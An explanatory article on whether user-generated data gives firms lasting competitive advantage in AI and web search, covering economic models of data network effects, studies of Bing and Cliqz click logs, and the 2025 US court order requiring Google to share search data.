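# Who controls fresh real-world data, and what it means for competition in AI

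## How a product's users generate data that improves it

Many firms record how people use their digital products and study the data to improve them. A navigation app collects positions and speeds from its users' phones to work out where traffic is slow. A music service records which songs a listener skips. The practice matters especially in artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits a large set of examples, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A firm with many users receives such examples every day as a by-product of its business, and a competitor without those users may have no way of getting them. Economists, regulators and the firms themselves disagree about how large this advantage is and how long it lasts.

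### Streams, stocks and kinds of data

A data stream keeps arriving from real use or measurement, while a stock is the data a firm holds at a given moment. A stock may have built up from a stream, or it may be a fixed collection, such as a set of labelled photographs that researchers assembled once and never added to. A rival can buy or copy a fixed collection in one transaction, if the owner and the law allow it, but a copy of last year's traffic data would not show this year's roadworks. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, distinguishes static data holdings from the feedback loops that start once a firm puts an AI system into use, and argues that market power increasingly lies in shaping future data rather than in accumulating datasets.

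Streams also differ in what they contain. Feedback data record how people respond to a system's output, such as by clicking on one search result over another, giving a thumbs-down, editing a suggested line of computer code, or asking a follow-up question that rephrases the first. Content is what people write, photograph or film for one another, such as forum posts and news reports. An AI system can learn language and facts from content, but not what people thought of the system's own output. Sensor and laboratory measurements record the physical world, such as road footage from a car's cameras or the shape of a protein. They require equipment in the right places, but they are useful even if nobody reacts to a product.

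Feedback data is the hardest of these for an outsider to replace, because only a product already in use generates it. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Google held enormous quantities of email and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said in 2015 that Google had no data set at all for this purpose, because nothing in its archives showed how people reply to a scheduling program.

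### The data network effect, link by link

A data network effect occurs when more users generate more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users, though any of these steps can fail. In an ordinary network effect, people value a product because others use it, as with a telephone or a messaging app. A driver using a navigation app, by contrast, cares whether its forecast is right, not who else uses it. Past users also contribute to a data network effect, because the firm may still have what it learned from them.

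Users generate useful data only if their ordinary use of a product leaves a readable signal. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, names Google's search engine, Google Maps and the music service Spotify as products with naturally strong feedback loops, and calls such products rare. Using them clearly shows what the person wanted, and this data improves the product without human help. Loops are weak in furniture, credit scoring and venture investing, where use is hard to track or the useful information arrives years later. A firm can strengthen a weak signal by design, as chatbot makers do when they ask users to choose between two answers. This takes users some effort, and the firm often has to pay staff to interpret the result. A contract can also break the link between use and improvement. When a provider sells a business a customised chatbot and keeps that customer's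 data separate, the data does not improve the general product.

Data improves a product only if somebody cleans it, analyses it and tests the changes it suggests. Aspenia Online's *A business model for digital integration* makes this point against economic models that treat learning as an automatic result of higher output. Often there is also little left to learn from more data. A smart thermostat quickly works out a household's preferred temperatures, which Hagiu and Wright see as one reason why Nest, the first maker of such devices, now faces strong competitors. This is an example of diminishing returns to data, where each further unit improves the product less than the one before.

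Finally, an improvement brings in more users only if they care about it and cannot get it elsewhere. A television can collect a lot of data on viewing habits, but buyers choose a set mainly for its picture quality and size. Rivals can copy a visible improvement, such as a more convenient screen layout, without the data behind it. They may also find substitute data. The Tokyo start-up VAAK used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software to spot shoplifting, but Hagiu and Wright point out that other start-ups can get similar video fairly easily. They contrast VAAK with the video app TikTok, whose record of its users' preferences has no good substitute.

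### Learning across users and within one user

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two ways a product can learn from its customers. With across-user learning, one person's use improves the product for everybody. For example, data from a driver stuck on a bridge improves the traffic forecast for all drivers heading there. With within-user learning, a person's use improves the product only for that person. A thermostat that learns when one household gets up works better for that household but not for its neighbours.

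Within-user learning, which uses a customer's own data to improve the product for that customer, helps an incumbent (a firm already established in a market) keep its existing customers. Anyone who leaves must start again with a rival's product that has no data about them, so switching becomes harder with every month of use. This doesn't help the incumbent attract new customers, because its product has no data about them either. Across-user learning does attract them, because they benefit from everyone else's use from their first day.

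Hagiu and Wright model two firms that set prices in each period, knowing that every sale will improve their product. If learning is only across users, a firm that wins the market in one period keeps winning because its lead keeps growing. They find that the conditions for winning are the same under within-user and across-user learning, but the winner earns more when learning is across users. Under within-user learning, customers who buy from the weaker firm improve what it can later offer them, so the stronger firm has to charge less to attract them. Under across-user learning, one purchase is too small to change either product, so the winner doesn't have to lower its price for this reason.

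An incumbent is safest when its product learns both from each customer's own data and from all customers' data. Customers will find a product hard to leave once it has learned from their own use, so they want to start with the one that others will also pick, since it will improve most. Everyone may then choose the incumbent because they expect others to. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, even though users can easily try a different one. Still, in *Data-enabled learning* they judge that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

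In their model, a new firm also has a way to compete. If it has little data but a better algorithm, it may have more left to learn than an established firm. Each customer is then worth more to it, so it can afford to offer its product below cost, provided investors will pay for the losses.

### A model of error and data

A small model helps to show what a lead in data is worth. Its first equation relates a product's error, the share of cases it gets wrong, to the firm's stock of data D:

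error = floor + c · D^(−α)

The floor is error that more data of this kind cannot remove, because the task is partly unpredictable or the algorithm is limited. The rest is reducible error. The constant c sets its scale, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly it falls as the stock of data grows. Machine-learning researchers often use a curve of this shape, which has diminishing returns, as an approximation. Halving the reducible error takes four times as much data at α = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much at α = 0.1.

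Another equation follows the stock from month to month:

D(t+1) = (1 − δ) · D(t) + the firm's share of new data

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each month. The firm keeps the rest and adds new data from its own users. If the whole market produces one unit of data a month, a firm's stock settles at its share divided by δ, the level at which new data just replaces the data that goes out of date.

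Suppose two firms use the same algorithm, and one has 90% of users while the other has 10%. Once their stocks of data have settled, the larger firm holds nine times as much data, and the smaller firm's reducible error is 9^α times as high. That is about 1.25 times as high at α = 0.1 and three times as high at α = 0.5. The relative difference in total error is smaller, because both firms have the same error floor. If the floor is 10% and the larger firm's reducible error is 2%, its total error is 12%. The smaller firm's total is 12.5% at α = 0.1, which few users would notice, and 16% at α = 0.5.

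A product's error rate does not show how much its errors matter to users, and Hagiu and Wright warn against judging the value of data by technical accuracy. They give the example of Mobileye's driver-assistance systems. A moderate amount of driving data may bring such a system to 90% accuracy, and much more is needed to reach 99% or 99.99%. Each additional amount of data improves accuracy by less, yet the last fraction can decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. At that stage, the system mostly has to learn to handle very rare situations, such as a dust storm, whereas a film recommender can be useful without learning its rare cases.

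If half of the data goes out of date each month (δ = 0.5), an entrant that starts with no data and immediately wins a steady share of users has half of its eventual stock after one month and 94% after four. If only 2% went out of date each month, it would have 8% after four months and would need more than eleven years to reach 94%. The table shows the entrant's stock as a percentage of its eventual level.

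| Months after entry | Half the data ages out each month | 2% ages out each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 8% |
| 12 | over 99% | 22% |
| 36 | over 99% | 52% |

When data ages quickly, old data is worth less and the current flow is worth more. An incumbent's five-year archive of traffic speeds therefore gives it little protection. A rival who buys that archive, or receives it under a court order, also gets little lasting help, because at δ = 0.5 only 6% of it is still current four months later. The rival needs a continuing supply of new data to keep up with the incumbent.

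The four months depend on a large assumption, that the entrant can win the users. The two equations don't include any reason for people to move to a product that starts out worse. The formula also gives an infinite error at D = 0, so in practice an entrant has to start with data from elsewhere, whether bought, public or produced by its own staff.

### When the loop concentrates a market

The shares in this example stay fixed, whereas in a real market they respond to quality. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study what happens when they do. In their model two firms take turns to invest in quality. Users pay nothing and move towards the better product, and each user brings in the same revenue, for example from advertising. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

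γx²/2 + a · x · (1 − share)

where share is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ (gamma) measures how difficult innovation is, and a measures how much user data matters to it. (Prüfer and Schottmüller write α for a, which would clash with the exponent above.) A firm that had every user in the last period pays only the first term. A firm that had none pays both in full.

A small lead then grows. The firm that is slightly ahead can improve its product more cheaply, so it invests more, draws more users and cuts its costs again. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the range of starting positions from which both firms keep their users shrinks towards nothing as the time horizon lengthens. Economists call this shift to a single dominant firm tipping. Innovation nearly stops afterwards. The losing firm stops investing because it knows the leader can match any improvement at lower cost,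 and the leader then has no reason to invest either. An entrant that also relies on user data generally needs more than half the market immediately after launch. It can manage with less if its technology is much cheaper, but a moderately better technology may not be enough.

A market can tip even when data ages quickly. The cost formula counts only the last period's users, as if all earlier data were worthless, and the market still tips. This happens because the leader collects more new data than its rivals and uses it to make improvements that last longer than the data stays useful.

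The result depends on several conditions. Quality must have no upper limit. Otherwise the leader stalls near the limit and the weaker firm can catch up, so the argument applies less to products whose error is already close to its minimum. Quality must also last reasonably well. If a product keeps only a fraction μ (mu) of its quality from one period to the next, for instance because tastes change, the gap between the firms shrinks on its own, and the proof of tipping then requires μ(μ + a/2γ) > 1. With the values Prüfer and Schottmüller use in an illustration, a = 0.4 and γ = 1, the product must keep slightly more than 90% of its quality each period.

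Above all, the data must be exclusive for a market to tip. If both firms have to share their user data, both face the same costs, and the mechanism behind tipping disappears. Prüfer and Schottmüller do not claim that sharing always makes society better off, since two firms then spend money on similar research, but their numerical results suggest a net gain when user data matters a great deal. In Hagiu and Wright's model, where firms compete on price, firms that expect to have to share their data have less reason to subsidise customers to get it, so losses to customers in the early years may offset their later gains.

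Tipping may also spread from one market to another. If data from one market makes it cheaper to improve quality in a second, a firm that dominates the first has a reason to enter the second. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect. Their example is Google Maps, which could use the many geographical questions people were already typing into Google's search engine.

Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, considers data much less important. He was Google's chief economist when he wrote the chapter, so he had an interest in the question, but his evidence can be judged on its own. In a test in which software identifies dog breeds from photographs, accuracy rises with the number of training images, but each additional image helps less. In the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest in image recognition, the winners' error rates fell for years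 although the number of training images stayed the same, so the gains must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise. Varian thought the main bottleneck at the time was skilled people, and he listed many ways to get data, including buying it, paying people to label it and generating it by computer.

ImageNet shows that a firm can improve a great deal without more data, but not how a firm with ten times as many images would have done against the others. Photographs of dogs also do not go out of date as traffic reports do. In another of Varian's examples, Google entered speech recognition with neither data nor experts. It hired experts, who set up a telephone directory that callers could use by voice, and the software learned quickly from millions of requests. An entrant can therefore create a stream of user data from nothing, though this one had Google's money. Prüfer and Schottmüller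 take the opposite view of the value of hiring, arguing that a firm that poaches the leader's best programmers still does not get the leader's user data.

The disagreement is largely about the values of α, δ and a in particular products, which theory cannot supply. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US institute sceptical of antitrust intervention, complains that real economic studies of data network effects are "few and far between". Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, also describes the course of learning effects as contested, because most models have value rising with network size while empirical work has found diminishing returns on some platforms.

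The same dispute now concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many other products. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi say feedback from data helped make Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft dominant, and ask whether AI markets will develop the same way. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls such concerns "unjustified and overstated".

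Foundation models complicate the question because they also need computing power, or compute, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. An article in the Network Law Review on work by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland describes a loop in which more users help a firm train its models better and pay for expensive training. A firm with many users and excellent models may therefore lead because of its data, the chips its revenue pays for, or both. Whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, depends partly on whether live data or compute limits rivals more. The answer also matters for policy, because an order to share data will not help competitors much if compute is the tighter limit. If live data is the tighter limit, a competitor with all the chips it wants may still fall behind. Researchers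 have had the most time to measure the effect of live data in search engines, the classic example of the loop.

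## Google's search logs: what clicks teach and how much more data helps

Before anyone types a query, a search engine uses programs called crawlers to fetch web pages and records what they find in an index. When a query arrives, the engine picks candidate pages from the index, ranks them and shows the top ones. It can judge a page partly by its words and the links that lead to it. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, used only links. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google began to use logs of its users' clicks in 2001, and that by 2003 it had overtaken Yahoo, which had sorted websites by hand.

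### From clicks to rankings

Click-and-query data are logs that pair a search with the results shown and what the user did with them. Suppose 1,000 people look for a pie recipe without butter. Most click the first result, because people tend to try the top link whatever it is, but 600 of them soon come back and settle on the third. A simple count of clicks would favour the first result, but most searches ended on the third, so the engine moves it up. The next searchers' clicks show whether the change helped. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found this pattern in logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where people clicked the top result more often right after Bing changed which page it put there.

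The US government's antitrust case against Google made some details of Google's methods public. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. A later decision on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (Judge Amit Mehta, 2025), describes two Google systems that depend on user data.

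The decision calls Glue a "super query log". It records the results Google showed for each query and what the user did next, such as clicking a result, hovering over it or leaving the page. Google uses this largely raw data to build signals, which are the measures it uses to score and rank pages.

Google trains its ranking model RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs (the decision redacts the percentage) and on scores from people it pays to rate search results. The model handles ordinary language well, so it can find a suitable page even when the query lacks the page's key terms, such as a page about lug nuts for someone who asks what holds a car wheel on. This ability particularly helped Google with long-tail queries, which so few people make that only a large search engine receives them often enough to learn from them.

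A Google witness testified that RankEmbed's training data are a small fraction of Google's traffic. A rival might therefore be able to train a similar model with far fewer users than Google has, though the redaction makes it impossible to say how many. Mehta still concluded that the RankEmbed models had contributed directly to Google's lead in quality.

User data also help before the ranking stage, because Google uses signals of a page's popularity to decide how often to crawl it again, which keeps the index up to date. The data also reach AI products through FastSearch, which Google derives mainly from RankEmbed. FastSearch quickly supplies a few web results on which an AI model can base an up-to-date answer. Google considered using click-and-query data in the first and broadest stage of training its Gemini models, but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost.

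### How much more Google sees

By 2020 Google received nearly 90% of all US search queries and about 95% of those on mobile devices. Mehta writes that this was nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined received, and 19 times as many on mobile. He also cites an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases entered on Google or Bing over seven days. Of these, 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, leaving about 2% that were entered on both.

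The figures show how many unusual requests reach Google alone. They do not mean that Bing lacked data for 93% of searches, because the analysis counted each phrase once, whether one person typed it or a million did. The most popular phrases are presumably among those that both engines saw, and an engine can also apply what it learned from one wording to a similar one.

Google's nine-to-one advantage in searches matters little for a common query. If people make a search 200,000 times a month, Google receives about 180,000 of these searches and its rivals about 20,000, which is enough to show which page people prefer. If they make it only 20 times, Google receives 18 and its rivals two, and clicks from two searches reveal very little about which page people prefer. Witnesses in the case called this the "80-20 problem". A new search engine with enough money can build an index that answers 80%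 of queries fairly soon. The remaining 20% are long-tail queries, whose answers often lie in obscure sources that the engine has to find and recognise as useful.

Search engines can also lack relevant clicks for local queries and queries about recent events, even when the wording is common. Many people search for a plumber, but the right answer differs from town to town, so clicks from one town don't help much in the next. After an earthquake or an election, last month's clicks can't show which pages about it are useful, and the engine with the most users is the first to collect enough new ones.

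Rare queries make up a large share of searches. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times in a year.

### How much more data improves results

Comparing results for common and rare queries is a poor way to measure the value of data, because common queries, such as "facebook", are often easy for almost any search engine to answer. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from two large engines to follow queries that were new to the engine as they gathered their first clicks. The click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result, rose by about two percentage points as a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches. The paper also raises the possibility that more data helps only up to an amount that any serious entrant could easily reach.

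Allcott and colleagues applied the same method to 43,991 queries of which Bing had no record in the previous year. They followed every search for them over the next year. The first people to look up a news event may be keener to click than later ones, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicking that came from a change in the top result. They fitted this curve:

click-through rate = r₀ + β · (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

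Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, r₀ is the starting rate, β (beta) sets the size of the gains and θ (theta) determines how quickly they shrink. At θ = 1 the curve becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of the data adds the same amount. With the estimated values, θ = 0.95 and β = 0.0056, a query's rate rises about 2.9 percentage points between its first search and its hundredth, and only another 3.8 points by its ten-thousandth.

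Bing has already achieved a large part of these gains. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's click-and-query data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In many of the other searches, people still find what they need on the results page itself or further down the list. The researchers call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, because it relies on strong assumptions and extends a curve for new queries to much more popular ones.

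A small search engine starts much lower on the curve. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a privacy-focused engine in Munich that has since closed. Cliqz collected click data through browser software that anonymously recorded what users searched for and clicked on any engine, including Google. In April 2020 it ran 5,000 queries from German users through its system at twelve levels of data, from 0.1% of its click records to all of them, while keeping its algorithm and index the same. Klein and colleagues then had people rate the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, alongside results from Google and Bing. The raters did not know which engine had produced which list.

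Klein and colleagues divided the queries into five groups by how often people made them. The last column of the table shows whether results were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

| Queries, from most to least common | Average searches a week | Share of traffic | Still improving with all the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Hardly |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Hardly |
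| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Hardly |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

For the three most common groups of queries, Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach the best quality its algorithm could produce, and raters found the results about as good as Google's. For the two rare groups, which made up 74% of traffic, Cliqz did much worse than either large engine, and its results kept improving as it used more data, right up to all it had. Google's own results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones.

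The 74% comes from one week of searches by a small engine's users. A query that appeared once in that sample may have reached Google thousands of times that week, so the figure is not comparable with the 38.7% from Bing. The method may also overstate the loss for rare queries. Cliqz reduced its data by multiplying each page's click count by a percentage and rounding down, so a page with one click dropped to zero at every level below 100%. If Cliqz had deleted half of its clicks at random, about half of those single clicks would have survived. Klein and colleagues think that on balance their method understates the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts and because real small samples are noisier. They also say the experiment cannot show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data.

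A field experiment in China also found that a small search engine gains from a leader's data. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a minor search engine that used the market leader's autocomplete service to suggest searches as users typed. The trial covered more than 2.3 million users over 108 days. When the engine removed the leader's suggestions for some users, clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%. The experiment tested access only to the leader's finished suggestions, so it does not show what the leader's raw logs would have been worth.

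### What a user's history adds

The studies of Bing and Cliqz count how often people have made a query. An engine may learn more from each click if it knows something about the person who clicked. Programmers and zookeepers who search for "python" want different pages, and an engine that has seen their earlier searches can learn from each group separately. Hagiu and Wright's distinction between across-user and within-user learning applies, but here the two reinforce each other.

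In *Data Network Effects*, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) analyzed about 80 million Yahoo searches made by some 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, and compared queries from users with longer recorded histories to queries from users with shorter ones. Among queries that started with a 25% success rate and received 10,000 more searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where histories were longer and about 4.8 where they were shorter. In both groups, the gains from additional searches shrank as searches accumulated.

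So diminishing returns for a single query do not rule out a lasting advantage for a large firm, which may also know more about each user and so learn faster from the same number of searches. The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), warns that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. The effect would also make logs without user identities less useful to a rival than the full logs are to Google.

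The evidence for this effect is weaker than an experiment would provide. The Yahoo data are a random sample in which the "long" histories averaged fewer than five searches per user. Queries that attract heavy users may also improve faster for other reasons. Google may make limited use of personal histories in ranking. Klein and colleagues cite a study of German searches which found that Google's results varied widely by region but rarely by person.

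### Why shorter logs seemed to do no harm

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, were more sceptical, finding little evidence that keeping logs for longer made searches more accurate. Under pressure from privacy regulators, Bing had cut the time it kept search data from 18 months to 6, and Yahoo had cut its own from 13 months to 3, then later extended it to 18. Chiou and Tucker used figures from the web-measurement firm Hitwise to see whether these changes affected the traffic that the engines sent to other websites, according to Slashdot's *Google, Bing, Yahoo Data Retention Doesn't Improve Search Quality, Study Claims*.

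These policy changes tested the value of old data, not of Google's larger supply of new data. Even Yahoo's shortest retention period was longer than the 70 days of logs used for RankEmbed. The retention study's results are therefore compatible with those of the Cliqz experiment, which removed recent clicks as well as old ones.

Yahoo may not have lost the most useful part of its old data either. eWeek's *Yahoo, Not Google, Moves Search Data Match Closer to an Endgame* reported that the company promised to anonymise its logs within 90 days, with some exceptions. A log without names or internet addresses can still show which result people chose for a query. Schaefer and Sapi, who measured quality for individual queries, add that Chiou and Tucker used a coarser measure. Worse results for rare searches could easily go unnoticed in total traffic.

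When Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months, it suggested that its shorter retention period had made it harder to keep pace with competitors that kept data for longer, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo Hopes Data Retention Change Will Stop Search Share Bleeding*. But Yahoo wanted to keep more personal data, so it had a reason to say this even if it wasn't true.

### Habit and defaults

Allcott and colleagues studied how far quality explains people's choice of Google. In 2024 they recruited US desktop users, installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and followed 1,461 of them for two months. When the researchers asked a group of Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it, only 1.2% switched to Bing. That alone doesn't show that nearly everyone knows Google is better and prefers it.

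The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Afterwards they asked the group to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected. A third group could earn $10 by changing their default to Bing for two days. Of those who did, 46% were still using Bing two months later, and 42% of the remaining Bing users in the survey said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Many people therefore use Google because they have never tried the alternative, and some will stay with whatever engine their browser uses.

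Users respond only weakly to better or worse rankings. For half of the people in the main $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results on each page. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The sample is too small to distinguish that drop from chance, or to rule out a fall of up to 9 points. Google's internal experiments, disclosed in the court case, similarly suggested that much worse results would not cost it much revenue.

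Allcott and colleagues combine these findings in a model of the US desktop market, where Google starts with 88.9% of users and Bing with the rest. Giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data would leave Google's share at 88.9%, because the data would improve Bing's results only slightly and few users would notice. If everyone knew how good both engines were and chose between them attentively, Google's share would fall to about 76%. Making Bing the default in every browser would cut it to about 50%, but consumers would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, since many would be using an engine they like less. Google's share therefore depends partly on its quality, as well as on habit and defaults.

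The model includes only two engines, and Bing is already a good one, so it cannot show what data would do for a newcomer like Cliqz, whose results for rare queries are poor enough to put people off. Reversing a page of results also leaves the right answer somewhere on the page, but an engine with too little data may never find it. The participants were paid survey-takers on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

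Defaults and data are also hard to separate as explanations for Google's success, because defaults generate data. About half of all US queries passed through defaults covered by Google's contracts, and Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta found that these contracts gave Google queries that rivals needed in order to improve, and he called scale "a cornerstone of Google's success". He also attributed that success to Google's engineers, its steady innovation and Microsoft's failure to respond to the rise of smartphones, and he declined to calculate how much of the data advantage came from the contracts. Google already had 80% of US queries in 2009, near the start of the period in question.

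The evidence suggests that data explains more of the gap between a small engine and Google than of the gap between Bing and Google, where defaults and unfamiliarity seem to matter more. The addition of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023 fits this view. Klein and colleagues treat it as a rough test of whether a better algorithm can make up for a lack of data. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, yet Google's worldwide share was still about 90% in September 2024, which they take as a sign that it cannot. But most Google users may never have tried the new Bing, in which case Bing's share would have stayed low however good it had become.

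## The US court order to share Google's search data

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group of states followed that December. On 5 August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google's default contracts had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against illegal monopolies. He then held a separate trial on remedies and published his decision on 2 September 2025. Three months later he issued the binding order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which stops Google from making its distribution contracts exclusive and requires it to give competitors some of its search data. Both sides have appealed.

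### User data as a "fruit" of the violation

Stopping an illegal practice still leaves the firm with what it gained, so US courts also try to deny a monopolist the "fruits" of its violation. Mehta took this rule from a 2001 appeal decision against Microsoft. He identified three fruits in Google's case: more than a decade without serious competition, extra revenue, and scale, meaning the volume of searches and the user data that comes with them. The illegal contracts had sent Google many searches that rivals might otherwise have learned from.

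Google argued that the court should first calculate how much of its data came from the illegal contracts, but Mehta found no precedent requiring this. The strength of the link between the contracts and Google's success still limited what he would order, because US courts require clearer proof of causation to break up a company than to regulate its conduct. Google's success also had lawful causes, so Mehta considered the evidence strong enough to justify data sharing but too weak to justify a forced sale of part of the business.

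Mehta doubted that ending exclusivity would restore competition on its own, since phone makers and browser developers would still want the best search engine. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that "today, that is still Google". The plaintiffs also wanted to ban Google from paying for default placement. Mehta refused, mainly because phone makers and browser developers depend on the money. Apple might also have kept Google as its default without being paid, which would have saved Google tens of billions of dollars. His refusal made data sharing more important, because rivals must still bid against Google for placement. To do so, they need a better or more distinctive product, and Mehta did not think they could build one without more user data.

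### What Google must share

The judgment gives competitors two kinds of data and two services.

| What competitors can get | How often | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about each page in Google's web index | Once, after certification | Marginal cost |
| User data behind Glue and RankEmbed | At least twice | Marginal cost |
| Google's search results | Query by query, for five years | No worse than other customers pay |
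| Google's text advertisements | Query by query, for five years | No worse than other customers get |

Marginal cost here means the extra direct cost of supplying the data, so competitors pay nothing towards what Google spent building its search engine and attracting users.

For each page in its index, Google must supply an identifier, the web address, the times it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a label for the type of device and a note of any duplicates. It does not supply the pages themselves, so a competitor still has to crawl them, extract their contents and build its own index. But the competitor starts with a list of addresses that includes the obscure sources needed for long-tail queries. The plaintiffs wanted regular updates, but Mehta allowed only one snapshot, which he considered enough of a "kick start". A snapshot soon lacks the latest news, but for years it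 may still lead to useful pages on subjects that change little, such as how to repair an old tractor.

The user data comes from Glue, Google's log of searches and responses, and from the search logs that train its ranking model RankEmbed. It covers only users in the United States. Google does not have to share its models, its ranking signals or the scores from its paid raters. After consulting the plaintiffs and a committee of experts, the court will decide how many times and how often Google must deliver the data.

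Two deliveries in six years would give competitors occasional batches of data rather than a continuous supply. RankEmbed uses 70 days of logs, so if each delivery covered a similar period, the two would cover about 140 of roughly 2,190 days. A competitor could use the logs to train a model that handles unusual wording better, and this improvement might last. The logs would be much less help with searches about an election held between deliveries. A competitor that needs to know what people are clicking on this week would still have to attract its own users.

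Privacy rules may reduce the value of the data further. The plaintiffs choose the safeguards after consulting the expert committee, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's explanation of the final judgment, warns that the data will probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals even with safeguards. The rare queries that small search engines most need can also be the easiest to trace to a person, so strong safeguards may remove some of the most useful records. If the court caps the number of deliveries, it must consider how useful the data remains once the safeguards are applied.

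### Who can receive it

Only a Qualified Competitor can use these provisions. It must offer, or be a potential entrant in, general search, search text advertising or certain AI products in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show a plan to invest and compete. The plaintiffs decide whether a firm qualifies, in consultation with the five experts on the Technical Committee. The Justice Department, the second group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can inspect Google's source code and interview its staff, and Google pays for the committee's work.

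Google asked that certified firms prove every year that they still qualify. It feared that a firm might obtain the data and then drop its plan to compete. The plaintiffs called annual checks "unnecessary red tape" and proposed investigating firms only when there was cause for suspicion. Mehta agreed with Google, because an investigation might begin only after a firm had misused people's data. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew their certification without difficulty.

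Recipients may not sell or pass on the data unless the Technical Committee or the court allows it. They may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search text advertisements or an AI product. The plaintiffs worried that "serving" users might exclude improving an algorithm, but Mehta said it did not. He also removed a restriction proposed by Google that would have limited the data's use to serving users in the United States, because a firm that runs one search system worldwide might otherwise have to build a second.

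### What the judge refused

The Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, holds five billion entries and 500 billion connections between them. The plaintiffs argued that Google's size helps it gather these facts, because publishers allow its crawler while blocking those of rivals, and businesses send it their opening hours to reach its many users. Mehta replied that he wanted to reduce the advantage Google gets from user data, and that the database does not come directly from that data. His narrow definition of scale leaves Google with another advantage that grows with its audience.

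Mehta rejected the request for advertising data, saying he lacked basic information about what it covered and had not seen enough proof that sharing the data would increase competition. He also rejected a proposal to give publishers more control over how Google uses their content, because it was unrelated to the illegal contracts.

A sale of Chrome, Google's web browser, would have affected the supply of new data more directly. Chrome's default setting sends Google about 20% of all US searches. But the plaintiffs never claimed that this default was illegal, and Mehta found the link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify a sale. He also expected Chrome to get worse under a new owner, because it relies on Google's systems for signing in, security and updates.

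### The finding on Gemini

The plaintiffs also asked for the user data that Google uses to train the AI models in its search engine and its Gemini chatbot. Mehta refused this too, and his reasons are among the most direct evidence on whether search data gives a firm an advantage in AI. He called the evidence that Google trains Gemini models on user-interaction data "sparse". He saw no proof that Google's AI products gave better answers because Google had more of this data. He also found that Gemini had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy or other technical tests. Google had judged click-and-query data not worth the cost of using in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training.

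Usage figures in the decision are further evidence that a huge archive of searches is not enough to make the best chatbot, since Google had one and Gemini still trailed ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that its share of the US market was about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million.

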